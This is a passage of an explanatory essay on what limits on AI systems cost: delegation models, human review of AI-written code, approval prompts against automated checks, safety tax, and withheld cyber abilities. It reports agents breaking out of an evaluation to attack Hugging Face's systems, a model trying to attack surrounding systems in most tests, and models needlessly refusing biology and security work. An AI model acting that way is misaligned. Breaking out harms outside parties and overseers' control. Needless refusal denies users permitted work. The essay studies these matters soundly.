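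Better information doesn't always make up for different aims. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the amount inside or leave it closed and get nothing. Her best choice is to open it, which gets her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the box before he decides. If he shared her aims, she could let him decide and get an average of 2.33. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it open. Letting him decide gets her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

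Whether Alice should delegate to Bob can also depend on which options each of them can access. In a third example, they have the same information and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those and two better ones. If each opens only boxes with an average value of at least zero, and every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Bob could then charge Alice a fee, which puts his interests at odds with hers, and still be worth using. With a fee of 1, for example, she would average 0.9.

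An AI system with greater reach may also do more damage. It might be able to manipulate people in ways its user couldn't, or get into high-stakes negotiations she would never have entered. A user who limits its reach can prevent some of this, but may lose the opportunities that made the system worth using.

The account therefore implies that people must avoid combining broad delegation with serious misalignment, but can accept some misalignment in a particular task. Legislatures already do something similar when they let an environmental agency set pollution limits but not income tax rates. The account also gives people a reason to depart from the ally principle, because a less aligned system may be the better choice if it is more accurate or has better options.

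But people can use the formula to decide whether to delegate only if they can estimate how likely the system is to have various aims, how accurate it is, and which problems it will face. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both sides maximize expected utility, which they acknowledge rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. They suggest that people could learn by alternating between delegating and deciding for themselves, then comparing the results. That is reasonable for small, repeated decisions, but they warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

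## What limits on AI systems cost in practice

The models in the previous section show what would be lost by limiting an AI system under given assumptions. Companies and researchers have begun to measure the losses from some limits in practice. Most of their data on agents come from software development, and many of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems.

Making an AI system safer doesn't always make it less useful. Suppose a company filters every request to its system, stopping 60 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. If the company makes the filter stricter, so that it stops 85 percent of harmful requests but also 10 percent of harmless ones, it has *moved along* the trade-off, giving up some usefulness for more safety. If it builds a better filter that stops 85 percent of harmful requests but still only 2 percent of harmless ones, it has *shifted*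 the trade-off, gaining safety with no further loss of usefulness. Legislators move along a trade-off when they lower an agency's cap, and shift it when they find an agency that knows as much but whose aims are closer to their own.

Researchers can tell the two apart only if they measure both safety and usefulness, and many studies measure just one.

### Human review

Software developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a medium-sized software company when AI tools began writing most of the code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per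 engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46 percent to each developer's use of AI tools. Code review changed at least as much as output did.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | End of the study |
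|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. Human reviewers commented on roughly 65 of those, up from 39, so they did more detailed reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

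These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by keeping human review as it was. If each reviewer had taken on no more pull requests than before, the company could have handled only 1.5 times its original number, or about half of what it actually produced. The loss might have been smaller, since the company could have moved more people into reviewing.

Detailed review also remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through detailed review, not by reviewing faster.

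The company produced much more code and didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, but it may have moved along the trade-off toward less control rather than shifted the trade-off itself. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

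Other companies have had similar problems. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that pull requests are outpacing human reviewers across organizations, and that some people now see human review as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. One company, StrongDM, includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to coding agents.

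Aghion and Tirole argued that a superior can gain from being overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when she can't interfere. A coding agent doesn't need that encouragement, so overloading its reviewer mostly weakens oversight.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users can also control a coding agent while it works. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before each action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users relaxed this control as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

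Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) They seem to have relied less on controlling the agent in advance and more on watching it and stepping in when it went wrong, much as a legislature might relax a statute and rely on hearings.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The underlying models also improved in those months, which could explain some of the change. The comparison between new and experienced users has a different weakness, because people who go on to use a product 750 times may have trusted it more from the start. All these figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show whether the extra freedom led to more harm.

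A later experiment gives a better idea of how much safety users give up when they stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

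Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode," in which an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to 943. Requiring approval for every action therefore takes users a lot of time and adds very little safety.

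Business customers who adopted auto mode also produced about 25 percent more pull requests, although they chose to adopt it and may differ from those who didn't. Compared with manual approval, the automated check seems to have let users get more done at less risk. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with all permission checks turned off. Those users still face a trade-off, because the check makes their work safer but sometimes stops them.

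The developer's figures call for some caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. That supports the experiment's findings, but an AI model did the grading, and flagged sessions aren't typical. The automated check also missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The company made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps.

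People may also be better at judging larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Some who rejected a plan probably just preferred a different one, but they were at least reading what the agent proposed. This suggests users could keep more control for the same effort by reviewing fewer but more important decisions.

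### Safety training and needless refusals

Developers also train models to behave safely, which can make them worse at other things. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces concern about this possible loss, called the "alignment tax," to work by Askell and others in 2021. In 2025, Huang and others described a similar "safety tax" on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

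*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. A model that solved 80 percent of a set of math problems before the training and 76 percent afterward would have a tax of four percentage points. A model that solved at least as many as before would have no tax.

Recent research suggests that the tax depends on how developers train the model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model generate its own safety examples instead of learning from another model's. On one small model, this gave better safety than a standard method, with comparable reasoning. Because the comparison is between two ways of making a model safe, it doesn't show that a model can be made safe without losing some ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic texts to the model's initial training and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),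 a survey of this kind of research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

Users are more likely to notice when a model refuses a harmless request. Such refusals seem fairly rare in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three models that anyone can download on 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the models refused 2.3, 2.7 and 4.3 percent of them. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of needless refusals was probably a little lower.

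Refusals are much more common when a harmless request resembles a dangerous one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older set. On a newer and harder set, FalseReject, they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 percent. Researchers write such prompts to provoke mistakes, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they suggest that the problem is worst for people whose work sounds dangerous.

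The same research shows that some needless refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. On another difficult set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4 percent of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2 percent. The filter therefore caused about three-quarters of the needless refusals. Anthropic could reduce the filter's share by improving the filter, without retraining the model.

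Biologists can face much higher refusal rates. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target. In one task, the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Across all three versions, the 19 models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

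A model can refuse often without being good at recognizing danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which in its standard form is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts. On this test, Anthropic had made the trade-off worse, since users lost more and gained no safety. Anthropic has since released newer models. The researchers work for a company and had run into such refusals themselves, and they used AI models to classify the answers.

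Even a low refusal rate can matter when an AI system carries out a long series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a system refused 3 percent of harmless steps at random, it would finish only 54 percent of 20-step jobs. In practice a system is likely to refuse the same kinds of job repeatedly, so a few users would have most of the failures.

Limits on AI systems may also reduce their usefulness more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures, for each language, how much less useful a model's answers to harmless questions become after safety training. Comparing the same model before and after training matters because it may have given poor answers in some languages to begin with.

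### Withheld abilities

Developers sometimes decide that an ability is too dangerous to offer to everyone. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review code for security problems and fix them, but will refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that attackers could exploit a flaw.

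A small group of testers gets fuller access. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI plans to extend access to more security professionals through Daybreak, its program for approved defenders.

Figures for the previous model suggest how large the difference between the versions can be. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced cybersecurity work in a test. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent, while a restricted version trained for security work completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters around the standard model raised its rate only to 2.0 percent, so most of the refusals came from the model's own training, unlike those of Claude Opus 5. The test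 is OpenAI's own, and its requests could serve either attackers or defenders, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the standard model refuses.

Most people lose little from these restrictions because they never need to attack a computer system. Security staff without special access lose more. A consultant at a small firm can use the public Astra to find and repair a flaw, but may need another tool to prove to a doubtful client that the flaw is dangerous. Attackers lose the same ability, which is the purpose of the restriction. The approved testers keep it, but Daybreak users have to verify their identity and accept monitoring.

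Some people lose access by mistake. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a program connects to Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend," but did not estimate how often this would happen. Delays also annoyed customers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the gradual release. The safeguards also burden OpenAI, which monitors all of the public model's work with tools and says this takes significant computing power.

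When OpenAI withholds an ability from the public, it gives up some competence for more control. Giving approved users fuller access can improve this trade-off compared with applying one rule to everyone, if OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers. This resembles the ally principle, except that the developer is deciding how far to trust the system's users as well as the system.

OpenAI also claims to have shifted the trade-off through training. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, says that OpenAI ran these tests without the public version's filters and monitors. The results therefore leave out the false alarms that OpenAI had warned users about.

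### The breach of Hugging Face

Too little control can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

However, safeguards that make a model refuse to attack computers would also have interfered with a test of how well it attacks them. Isolating the test from outside systems would probably have interfered less, because the agents could still have attempted the tasks. OpenAI strengthened this isolation after the breach, along with its monitoring and alignment training.

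While it made these changes, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on August 28, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. Fortune reports that the pause also delayed Astra's release by several weeks. During the pause, OpenAI moved along the trade-off by giving up progress for safety. If the new controls let it train as quickly as before at less risk, they have shifted the trade-off, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much they slow the work.

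In the standard model of delegation, a principal who allows too much discretion bears the loss. Here, Hugging Face bore part of the loss even though it had delegated nothing. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to choose weaker limits than would be best for everyone.

Ideally, an agent wouldn't need such tight limits. OpenAI used some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests with its production safeguards turned off. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. On this evidence, training reduced the risk without making the model useless for the work. But the test is OpenAI's own, and the company warned in a note added to the system card on September 9 that a lack of failures in such tests doesn't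 establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
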